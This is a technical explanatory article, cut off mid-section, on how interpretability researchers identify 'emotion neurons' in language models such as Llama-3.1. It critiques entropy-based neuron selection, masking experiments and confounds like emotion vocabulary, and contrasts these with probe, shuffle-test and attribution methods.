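# Attributing emotion concepts to neurons in language models, and telling a concept from its correlates

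## What it means to say that a neuron encodes an emotion

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it passes the text through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what the numbers in those layers represent. Some have looked for emotions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched two of Meta's Llama models for individual neurons that respond to one emotion more than to others, and assigned more than a thousand neurons to each of six emotions. The idea extends the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in 2017.

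The claim "this neuron encodes anger" is about an emotion concept, meaning whatever in the model represents anger, in any text and for any character. It doesn't imply that the model feels anger, and the methods behind the claim could not detect such a feeling. Even apart from feeling, people mean quite different things by the sentence, and some of these are much easier to prove than others.

### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

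A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for emotion neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 such layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (also called the MLP), which processes each token separately.

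The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward part. Most current models use a gated version of it called SwiGLU, which goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *Prox* (2026) lists Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral among its users. Write $v$ for one token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = g\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad g = f(vW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (vW_{\text{up}})$$

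where the three $W$s are tables of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $f$ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. Each entry of $g$ belongs to one neuron. The entry $g_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation on this token, and row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ holds its output weights, a fixed vector as long as the residual stream. What the neuron contributes to the layer's output is the one multiplied by the other, which is also how *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines an MLP neuron.

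Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a gated neuron as reading the residual stream along two directions, the gate and the linear input, and writing along a third. They also point out that a strong activation can be negative, which talk of neurons "firing" hides. If the gate reading is 3 and the linear reading is 2, then $f(3)$ is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If the linear reading is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them.

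The emotion studies measure neuron activation differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, use the full product $g_j$. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take speech as input, records only the gate signal. Lee and colleagues give the older formula without a gate and count a neuron as active whenever its input is above zero, although the Llama models they tested are gated. If only the gate is measured, a neuron could be counted as active for anger while it pushes the residual stream away from what its output weights represent.

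### Directions, probes and interventions

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. Wang and colleagues compute the direction for anger by averaging the model's activations over angry replies and subtracting the average over all six emotions. A direction usually involves many neurons.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "sadness", from a model's activations. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the label, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats training a probe as a way to estimate how much. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

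Interventions such as ablation and steering address that. Ablation, which Lee et al. and Zheng et al. call masking, removes a neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. The experimenter then runs the model again and looks at what changed. In steering, the experimenter raises a neuron's activation, or adds a direction to the residual stream, to push the output towards a concept.

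A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. How common such neurons are affects whether emotion concepts can be attributed to single neurons. In their review of earlier work, Gerstner and Schütze cite an argument by Elhage and colleagues that models store features as overlapping directions, which would leave many single neurons without a clear label. They also cite a middle position from Gurnee and colleagues, that features correspond to small combinations of neurons and sometimes to a single neuron.

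### Which emotions

Most of the neuron studies take their list of emotions from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued in 1992 for a set of basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Lee, Wang, Zheng and their colleagues all use these six. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, instead uses Robert Plutchik's eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Plutchik's scheme also grades each emotion by strength, and Keeman's test texts are meant to express the strongest form, such as rage for anger and grief for sadness.

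Other psychologists place emotions on continuous scales, usually valence (how positive or negative a state is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is). Language models show traces of these scales too. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports an axis in Llama-3.1-8B's activation space with happiness and excitement towards one end and anger and fear towards the other. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the main axes of the emotion vectors Anthropic found in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 approximate valence and arousal.

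The choice of emotion list affects what a search can find. Ekman's six emotions include one that is plainly positive and four that are plainly negative. A neuron that responds to anything cheerful will look like a happiness neuron because the list has no other cheerful category. A neuron that responds to unpleasantness in general spreads its activity over four categories, so it looks unselective.

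### Recognising, expressing and self-representing

Suppose a customer writes an angry message to a chatbot about a parcel that never arrived. The model may recognise the anger, which it can show by labelling the emotion when asked. It may express anger, for instance by drafting a furious letter to the courier for the customer. It may also represent the assistant character whose lines it writes as being in an emotional state, such as frustration after a third failed attempt to trace the parcel.

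A neuron could matter for one of these and not for the others. Keeman mentions that neuroscientists studying humans distinguish receiving emotional input from producing emotional behaviour, and attribute them to different brain systems. This is only an analogy for a transformer, but it is a reason not to assume that the neurons that help a model label an emotion correctly also shape an angry reply.

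Nearly all the neuron studies test whether the model recognizes emotion. Lee and colleagues show the model a dialogue, ask it to pick one of six emotions, and score the answer. The speech study also uses an emotion-recognition task. Zheng and colleagues present their work as steering emotional expression, but they too measure which label the model picks and don't have it write emotional prose. For example, they raise the activations of the fear neurons while the model classifies a sentence that is not fearful, and count a success when the model now answers "fear".

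Wang and colleagues do test how models express emotion. They tell the model "Always reply in anger", give it an everyday event to respond to, and have GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judge whether the style of the reply fits. They also complain that earlier work, including that of Lee and colleagues, studied how models recognise emotion in text but not how they generate it.

None of these neuron studies tests the assistant's own state. The closest work studies directions instead of neurons. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* starts from the observation that training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits. The underlying paper of the same title, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, according to the summary in *Functional Emotion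 Without Character*.

### Four claims in one sentence

Neuroscientists have a longer history of saying that some response "represents" some feature, and a longer history of disagreeing about what would show it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence into four kinds: sensitivity, invariance, functionality and specificity. Carried over to a neuron N and the emotion anger, their scheme suggests four separate claims:

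1. N is more active on angry text than on other text.
2. N tracks anger itself, and not a correlate, meaning some feature of text that tends to come along with anger.
3. The model uses N when it handles anger.
4. N serves anger and little else.

Pohl and colleagues do not rank their four kinds of evidence, and the claims do not form a series in which each implies the one before it. For example, a model may use N when it handles anger even though N tracks only angry words.

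It is easy to show that N is more active on angry text. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer passed the threshold for selectivity to a given Ekman emotion, and for sadness the figure was 98%. Calling a neuron a sadness neuron on this basis barely distinguishes it from the others. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", places this kind of claim at its lowest level, where an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are.

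The claim that the model uses N is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) requires both information and use. The part of the model must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, also requires information and use, and adds a third condition, that it must be possible for the activations to be wrong. The 2025 paper rejects this addition, but the condition is still useful for assessing an emotion neuron, because what counts as an error depends on what the neuron is supposed to represent.

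The claim that N serves anger and little else is false if N is polysemantic. For example, the model might rely on N both for anger and for closing brackets in computer code. Two measurements are relevant to this claim. Selectivity is the degree to which the neuron's activity is concentrated on one emotion, and specificity is the degree to which an intervention on the neuron affects only that emotion. (Pohl and colleagues use "specificity" differently, for the share of a response's variation that the feature explains.) The two measurements can give different results, since ablating a neuron that is active only on angry text may still disturb the model's handling of disgust.

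That leaves the claim that N tracks anger and not something that accompanies it, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### "I am absolutely furious"

Take the sentence "I am absolutely furious". A neuron that detects anger should be active on it. So should a neuron that detects the word "furious" and its synonyms. From this sentence, or from ten thousand like it, nobody can tell which of the two they have found. Other sentences do separate them:

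| Text | Anger detector | Word detector |
|---|---|---|
| "I am absolutely furious." | active | active |
| "He threw the report across the table and told her to get out." | active | silent |
| "'Furious' is an adjective with seven letters." | silent | active |
| "The meeting starts at nine." | silent | silent |

The grammar sentence shows why Harding's condition is useful. A neuron's activation on that sentence is an error if the neuron stands for anger, but correct if it stands for the word.

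Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same trap with apples. An experimenter looks for the brain's response to ripeness, but uses a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. The response that turns up may be a response to red. Their remedy is to ask how much the response reveals about the feature once the rival feature is held fixed. Let $s$ be whether a text conveys anger, $n$ whether it contains an anger word, and $r$ the neuron's activation. They define

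$$\text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r \mid n)}{H(s \mid n)}$$

Here $H(s \mid n)$ is the uncertainty about anger that remains once we know whether the word is there, and $I(s;r \mid n)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the neuron removes. With equal numbers of the four kinds of text in the table, a perfect anger detector scores 1 and a perfect word detector scores 0. If every angry text in a dataset contains an anger word and no other text does, then $n$ determines $s$. The numerator and denominator are then both zero, so the score is undefined, and adding more data of the same kind would not change that.

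Actual datasets are rarely that bad, but several have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lee and colleagues had a language model write dialogues that "vividly convey" the emotion, and they describe the dialogues as containing explicit emotion expressions. Keeman gives the example of a probe that finds sadness in "I was devastated by the loss", and says every earlier study relied on such vocabulary. That is slightly too strong, because Wang and colleagues banned explicit emotion words from their event descriptions, although the instruction before each event names the emotion.

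Even without emotion words, the rest of a text's vocabulary can reveal a good deal about the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) took stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion or use its synonyms, and represented each story by an average of fixed word vectors, which ignores word order and context. These averages identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 11.2% for always guessing the most common one. The rival feature may also be something other than vocabulary. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's emotion vectors may track the situations that people describe in emotional language.

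An intervention alone does not solve the problem. If the model relies on a detector of the word "furious" to label "I am absolutely furious", then ablating that detector will make the model worse at labelling anger, just as ablating a true anger detector would. The predicted effects differ only for texts like the one about the thrown report, which express anger without naming it.

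## Selecting neurons by when they fire

### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron came from a recurrent network, a kind of model quite unlike today's language models. A recurrent network reads text one piece at a time and updates a running summary after each piece. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of a common recurrent design, with one layer of 4,096 units. Each piece of text was a single byte, roughly one letter. They trained the network for about a month to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

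To see what the model had learned, the researchers ran it on whole reviews, recorded the final values of all 4,096 units, and trained a probe to predict from those values whether each review was positive or negative. The probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. They had chosen this penalty because it worked better with few labelled examples, which suggested that most units were irrelevant. When they compared how much each unit contributed, they found one that tracked sentiment directly.

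A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a set of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. At +1 the model wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it mostly wrote complaints. Some of the negative samples still contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

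This work differs from the later work in two ways. The unit is an entry in the network's running summary, so it is more like an entry of the residual stream than a neuron in a feed-forward layer. Sentiment here also means only valence, so the unit's value could not be used to distinguish anger from sadness.

### How much sentiment the other units carried

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, went back to the published model and asked how well a classifier does without the famous unit. They retrained the probe on four sets of reviews, using all the units, all but the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone:

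| Accuracy (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Without the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

(SST and MR are short film reviews, CR is customer reviews of products, and IMDB is full-length film reviews.)

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. Of 1,000 classifiers then trained on SST, each with 100 randomly drawn units, most beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the results. The comparison favors the classifiers, which had 100 inputs against the neuron's one, but it is enough to refute the conclusion that nearly all the sentiment information was in a single unit. The 2017 comparison could not have shown that nearly all the information was there. If one unit alone does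 almost as well as all the units together, the others add little to it, but this would also happen if they carried copies of the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and still found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment, though with the sign reversed. They removed this unit only from the classifier's input. The language model kept it while reading, so it could still influence the values of the other 4,095 units. Their result is therefore about where the information is. The experiment that fixed the unit's value remains better evidence about what the model uses when it writes.

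Adding one word to the end of each test review exposed a more awkward problem. With "Wonderful" at the end, the accuracy of the classifier on all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17% on SST, close to guessing. With "Terrible", it fell to 72.16%. On the longer IMDB reviews, adding one word had little effect, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that averaged the units over the whole text hardly changed. The units' final values therefore reflected, in large part, the sentiment of the last few words. This is the same problem the previous section described with "furious", found two years after the first sentiment neuron and well before anyone looked for anger.

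### Scoring a neuron by its entropy

Lee and colleagues looked for emotion neurons without a probe, by adapting a method that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) invented in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons for French, Chinese and other languages in multilingual models. The method uses only how often a neuron fires, meaning how often its activation is above zero.

For a neuron $u$ and an emotion $e$, let $f_{u,e}$ be the number of tokens in dialogues with that emotion on which the neuron fires, and $T_e$ the number of tokens in those dialogues altogether. Every token takes the label of its dialogue, so "the" in an angry dialogue is an anger token. The method computes

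$$P_{u,e} = \frac{f_{u,e}}{T_e}, \qquad \hat P_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{u,e'}}, \qquad H_u = -\sum_{e} \hat P_{u,e} \ln \hat P_{u,e}$$

$P$ is the neuron's firing rate on each of the six emotions, and dividing by the sum turns these rates into shares. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 if the neuron fires on only one emotion and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if it fires equally often on all six. Lee et al. select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Zheng et al. and the speech-model study use related selectors.

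Suppose a neuron fires on 10% of anger tokens and 2% of the tokens for each other emotion. The rates add up to 0.20, so the shares are 0.5 for anger and 0.1 for each of the rest, and

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.35 + 1.15 = 1.50$$

This neuron fires five times as often on anger as on anything else, and its entropy is still most of the way to the maximum. Here it is next to three other invented neurons:

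| Neuron | Firing rates | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 on anger, 0.02 on each other emotion | 1.50 |
| B | 0.000005 on anger, 0 elsewhere | 0 |
| C | 0.60 on anger, 0.50 on each other emotion | 1.79 |
| D | 0.10 on anger and on disgust, 0.01 on each other emotion | 1.26 |

Neuron B fires on five anger tokens in a million and on no others. It gets a perfect score and ranks first, although it can hardly affect how the model handles anger. Neuron C has a larger absolute gap between anger and the rest than A does (10 percentage points against 8), but this barely affects its score because the method uses only ratios. Neuron D scores better than A even though it doesn't distinguish anger from disgust, because a neuron that fires selectively for two emotions can still have low entropy.

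Tang and colleagues recognized the problem with neuron B, so they also require a neuron's firing rate on at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, this threshold was 0.515, so a selected neuron fires on more than half the tokens of some language. Even neuron A would fall far below the threshold. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), a later study of language neurons, uses the same filter.

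Lee and colleagues describe no such floor. They say their method was inspired by Tang and colleagues, then give the formulas above and the 1% cut. Followed as written, their method would rank neurons like B at the top. They may have kept the floor without mentioning it, and their counts are weak evidence that they did.

Counting how often a neuron fires also ignores how strongly it fires. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a neuron whose activation is always positive but much higher for some languages than for others. It fires on every token, so its entropy is at the maximum and the entropy method doesn't select it. The paper instead compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages, including negative ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the single-language neurons selected this way did 4.9 times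 as much damage per neuron to the model's performance on Wikipedia text in the target language as ablating those selected by the entropy method.

### The search in two Llama models

Lee and colleagues had language models write dialogues meant to contain exactly one emotion each, because real conversations tend to mix several. They started from 315 topics and had GPT-4o supply alternatives, such as "Los Angeles" for "New York", until they had 5,040. For each topic and each of Ekman's six emotions, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten short dialogues between two characters, for a total of 302,400. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash then classified the emotion in each dialogue. Lee and colleagues kept the 293,715 dialogues for which at least two of the three models chose the intended emotion. They set aside 5% of these to test the effect of masking and used the rest for the search.

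The published numbers do not quite fit this description. Ten dialogues for each of 5,040 topics is 50,400 per emotion, and filtering can only lower that, but the final data contain 55,054 happiness dialogues and 51,549 sadness dialogues, compared with 38,709 for surprise. The six counts also add up to 293,725, which is ten too many. Perhaps some dialogues changed category when the checking models outvoted the intended label. If some surprise dialogues were relabeled as happiness, that would matter because the masked models confuse those two emotions.

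Lee and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the 8B model they report 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,629 for fear, 1,598 for disgust, 1,570 for sadness, 1,320 for happiness and 1,070 for surprise. In the 70B model, sadness had the most (8,314), ahead of anger (7,910), and surprise again had the fewest (4,976). In the 8B model, these neurons are scarce in the early layers and most common in the middle, with a slight rise near the end. In the 70B model, they are already common in the earliest layers and become less common in later ones.

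These counts do not match a 1% selection in any obvious way. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total, so 1% is about 4,588. The six counts add up to 9,069, nearly twice that. The 70B model has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, so 1% is about 22,900. The three counts above add up to 21,200. Surprise is the smallest group and sadness the largest, so the total for all six must be between about 36,000 and 46,000.

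So the typical selected neuron must count for more than one emotion, but Lee and colleagues do not say how they assign neurons to emotions. They cannot have assigned each neuron only to the emotion on which it fires most, because the counts would then add up to 4,588. They also cannot have made a separate 1% cut for each emotion, because all six counts would then be equal. Tang and colleagues use a rule that produces this pattern. They assign a neuron to every language on which its firing rate clears the floor, which in LLaMA-2 70B gives 34,527 assignments for about 23,000 neurons. If Lee and colleagues did the same, they did use the floor, and neurons like B are not a problem. But "anger neuron" would then mean only a neuron whose firing rate varies a lot across the six emotions and is high on angry text. It might fire even more often on text expressing disgust.

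The overlap between the groups is consistent with this. Anger and disgust have an overlap ratio of about 48% in the 8B model and 43% in the 70B model. Fear and sadness also share many neurons, while happiness shares only about 4–8% with anger and disgust in the 8B model. Lee and colleagues say the ratio is the same in both directions but do not define it further. If it is the shared neurons as a fraction of the smaller group, the anger and disgust groups in the 8B model share about 770 neurons. If it is a fraction of both groups combined, they share about 1,130, or 71% of the disgust neurons. Either way, at least about half of the neurons labelled "disgust" are also labelled "anger". Lee and colleagues read this as a shared negative signal, which seems right, but it also means that for these neurons the method has found something broader than either emotion.

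### What masking did

To test whether the neurons matter, Lee and colleagues masked each group and had the model label the emotion of held-out dialogues. Masking the disgust neurons in the 8B model reduced its accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the surprise neurons in the 70B model reduced its accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. The other effects they discuss were much smaller. In the 8B model, masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the disgust neurons barely changed accuracy on disgust.

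They also masked neurons in only some of the 70B model's layers. Masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise by 4.15% in the bottom layers alone, 10.46% in the middle layers alone, and 20.75% in all layers. The 20.75% is relative to the starting accuracy, which fell from 93.17% to 73.83%. For fear, masking all layers reduced accuracy by only 2.44%.

In another test they varied the "masking ratio" from 1% to 5%. The ratio probably refers to the selection cut, so that "1%" means the full group from the original search and "5%" means a group from a looser one. They describe the first step as masking just 1% of the surprise neurons and report a fall of more than 20%, but if that description were literally true, masking about 50 neurons would do as much harm as masking all 4,976. If the ratio is the selection cut, the surprise result is little evidence of how concentrated the emotion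 is. It does show that loosening the cut adds little damage for surprise (a fall of 21–22%), while for anger the loss grows from about 2% to 4–5%.

When the anger neurons were masked, the model's wrong labels for the dialogues were mostly disgust, and when the disgust neurons were masked, they were mostly anger. Happiness and surprise were confused in the same way. The model rarely mistook a positive emotion for a negative one. This is what one would expect if the masked neurons helped distinguish similar emotions while something else tracked valence.

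It also suggests a less favourable explanation for the big drop for disgust. If masking shifts the model's answers from "disgust" to "anger" in doubtful cases, accuracy on disgust falls and accuracy on anger rises, even if the model recognises neither emotion any better or worse. Many 8B neurons are labelled for both anger and disgust, so masking the anger group also removes at least about half of the disgust group, and such a shift could explain why accuracy on anger rose. Counting how often the masked model answers "anger" to dialogues that convey something else would test this.

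Lee and colleagues explain the missing effects by suggesting that the groups share neurons and that other neurons compensate when one group is removed. They warn that an unchanged score does not show that a model has no neurons for the emotion.

Compensation of this kind does happen. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of how the field tests its claims, cites work on a "hydra effect", in which redundant pathways make up for an ablated component. Overlap between groups is a much weaker part of the explanation. Masking the anger group also masks any neurons it shares with the disgust group, so those neurons cannot compensate. If other neurons do compensate, they must be outside the anger group, which means that neurons not labelled "anger" can also recognise anger.

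A simpler explanation is that the model may never have relied on the selected neurons to recognise anger or happiness. A neuron can fire selectively on angry text and have almost no influence on the answer, like neuron B in the table or any neuron whose output later layers don't use.

Research on language neurons has a close precedent. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested the entropy method on Llama-3.1-8B and found that ablating the neurons it assigned to English did no measurable damage to the model's English. Ablating the English neurons chosen by the paper's own selector raised the model's average prediction error on English Wikipedia text (the negative log-likelihood per token) by 1.47. So in that case the entropy method had picked the wrong neurons, and the lack of damage was not due to the model compensating in the language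 it knows best. Llama-3.1-8B is the base version of the 8B model in which Lee and colleagues found no effect for happiness and anger. This does not prove that the wrong neurons were also picked for those emotions, but it makes that explanation at least as plausible as theirs.

Masking could hardly have counted against emotion neurons in this study, because Lee and colleagues take a drop in accuracy as confirmation that the neurons are real and, where there is no drop, infer that other neurons compensated. Masking two or three related groups together would help to show whether other neurons compensate or the selected neurons have no effect. If accuracy on anger holds up without the anger neurons because disgust or fear neurons compensate, it should collapse when those are masked too. If the anger neurons had no effect, accuracy should stay up, provided the additional neurons also have none.

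They also report no test with random neurons, and masking any set of well over a thousand neurons might disrupt a difficult six-way choice. Tang and colleagues did run this control, using GPT-4 to grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers to questions in several languages on a scale of 1 to 10. The Chinese answers averaged 4.30 normally, 4.18 with random neurons switched off, and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons switched off. The large drop for disgust would probably exceed the drop from masking random neurons, but the 2% falls for anger and fear might not.

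### Would shuffled labels give emotion neurons too?

Lee and colleagues first ask whether emotion neurons exist, and they base their answer on how many neurons their search returns. That number can't show whether the model has neurons for emotions, because a rule that selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy will select 1% of the neurons in any model on any data. If someone replaced the six emotions with six days of the week and assigned the dialogues to them at random, the rule would still return about 4,588 "weekday neurons" from the 8B model.

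*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a well-known warning about this kind of mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model. The experimenters set its weights at random, so that it had learned nothing, then correlated its internal values with the sentiment of 300 film reviews and found several "significant" correlations. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but the paper argues that harder cases survive the correction, and that findings about trained models need a comparison with a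 model or dataset in which the claimed property is known to be absent.

For emotion neurons, the easiest comparison is with shuffled labels. One keeps the dialogues and neuron activations fixed, randomly reassigns the emotion labels, and recomputes all the entropies. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what entropies to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations. One then calculates the percentage of neurons whose entropy with the real labels is lower than, say, 99% of the entropies with shuffled labels. If about 1% of neurons pass, that is no more than chance would produce. If 20% pass, many neurons do fire differently depending on the emotion, and selecting only the 1% with the lowest entropy was too strict.

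The shuffle relabels whole dialogues rather than single tokens because neighbouring tokens tend to be about the same thing. A neuron that fires on the word "cockroach" may fire five times in one dialogue about a cockroach and never again. Those five firings share one label under *every* shuffle, so the neuron's entropy is always 0, and the comparison correctly shows that a score of 0 is unremarkable for a neuron that fires so rarely. Shuffling single tokens would scatter the five firings over several emotions and make the real score look unusually low.

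Neurons that fire rarely can get a perfect score of 0 by luck, even if each firing comes from a separate dialogue. With six equally common emotions, the chance that five dialogues all have the same label is $(1/6)^4$, or 1 in 1,296. In a model with 458,752 neurons that each fired in only five dialogues, about 354 would score 0 by chance. With three dialogues, the chance is 1 in 36 and about 12,700 neurons would score 0, nearly three times the number that the 1% cut selects. In real models far fewer neurons fire this rarely, and an activity floor removes those that do. Lee and colleagues don't report a comparison with shuffled labels, which would have been especially useful because it is unclear whether they used an activity floor.

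I would be surprised if their neurons failed it entirely.

Passing a shuffle test would be weak evidence that a neuron represents an emotion. Angry and happy dialogues use different words, and with nearly 300,000 dialogues, even small differences in firing rate stand out from chance. Shuffling breaks the link between a dialogue and its emotion, but it also breaks the link between the emotion and everything that goes with it, including the explicit emotion words in these dialogues. A neuron for the word "furious" would therefore pass as easily as a neuron for anger. Even a model with random weights might produce some neurons that pass, since it also gives different words different vectors.

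The entropy method comes from research on language neurons, where much of what it labelled as language turned out to be script, a correlate of language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the method to find language neurons in several Llama and Gemma models, then repeated the search with the same sentences rewritten in Latin letters. Neurons that represent Hindi, for example, should mostly be selected in both scripts. But for most of the languages tested, the neurons common to both versions made up less than 30% of all the neurons selected for either. Shuffling the words within each sentence, which ruins the grammar but keeps the script, changed the selection far less.

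## Ranking neurons by what they add to the output

Attribution methods score a neuron by how much it contributes to a target further along in the model, such as the probability of an answer or the strength of an emotion direction in the residual stream. Counting how often a neuron fires does not show whether it affects what the model does next. The researcher has to choose the target, and if it does not match the concept being studied, the scores will be precise but will measure contributions to something else.

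### Direct contribution

At each token, a neuron adds its activation multiplied by its output weights to the residual stream. Let $w_j$ be neuron $j$'s output weights and $v_e$ a direction of length 1 that represents emotion $e$. The neuron's direct contribution to the emotion is

$$c_j = g_j\,\beta_j, \qquad \beta_j = w_j \cdot v_e$$

The alignment $\beta_j$ measures how far the output weights point along the emotion direction. It is the same for every text, while the activation $g_j$ changes from token to token. Here are three invented neurons:

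| Neuron | Activation | Alignment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| R | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Q's output weights match the emotion direction best, but Q is barely active, so it adds little. R's output weights point away from that direction, but its activation is negative, so it pushes the residual stream towards the emotion. A method that counts a neuron as active only when its activation is above zero would miss R, although R contributes more than four times as much as Q.

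If the layer had only these three neurons, the projection of its output on the emotion direction (the amount of the output that lies along that direction) would be 1.09. The formula is exact because contributions always add up in this way.

The target can also be a word. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of scoring neurons against such a target. They gave Llama-7B 3,141 prompts with factual answers, such as a language or a capital city. For each prompt they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and measured the probability of the correct answer. These are six of their results:

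| How they chose the ten neurons | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 21.5% |
| Size of the activation | 22.9% |
| Size of the activation × length of the output weights | 22.6% |
| How highly the output weights rank the answer among all words | 18.1% |
| Size of the activation × that ranking | 13.0% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 9.2% |

The last rule scores a neuron by $\log p(y \mid x + g_j w_j) - \log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the answer and $x$ is the residual stream before the neuron adds $g_j w_j$. Zeroing the ten most active neurons did no harm. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that such neurons may promote words that compete with the answer.

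Ranking neurons by direct contribution misses those that hardly affect the answer directly but activate later neurons that do. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons and find them with a separate score. The important feed-forward query neurons were mostly in early and middle layers, while the neurons with the largest direct contributions were all in deep layers. For emotion concepts, an early neuron might respond to an insult and activate later neurons that push the output towards anger, even though its own output weights don't point towards anger.

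### Gradients and knowledge neurons

Gradient methods can include these indirect effects. The gradient measures how much the output changes for a small change in a neuron's activation, taking all the later layers into account. Researchers can compute it for every neuron with a single backward pass, which runs through the network from output to input. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates how much the neuron adds to the output compared with an activation of zero.

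This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the probability of an answer rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 0.9. If the activation is 4 on some text, the slope there is 0, so the estimate is also 0, even though switching the neuron off would reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, multiplies the activation by the average slope along the path from 0 to that activation. In the example, the slope is 0.8 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.2, so the estimate is $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$, which is correct.

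Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this method to look for neurons that express single facts in BERT. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", let $P(z)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is set to $z$. The neuron's score is

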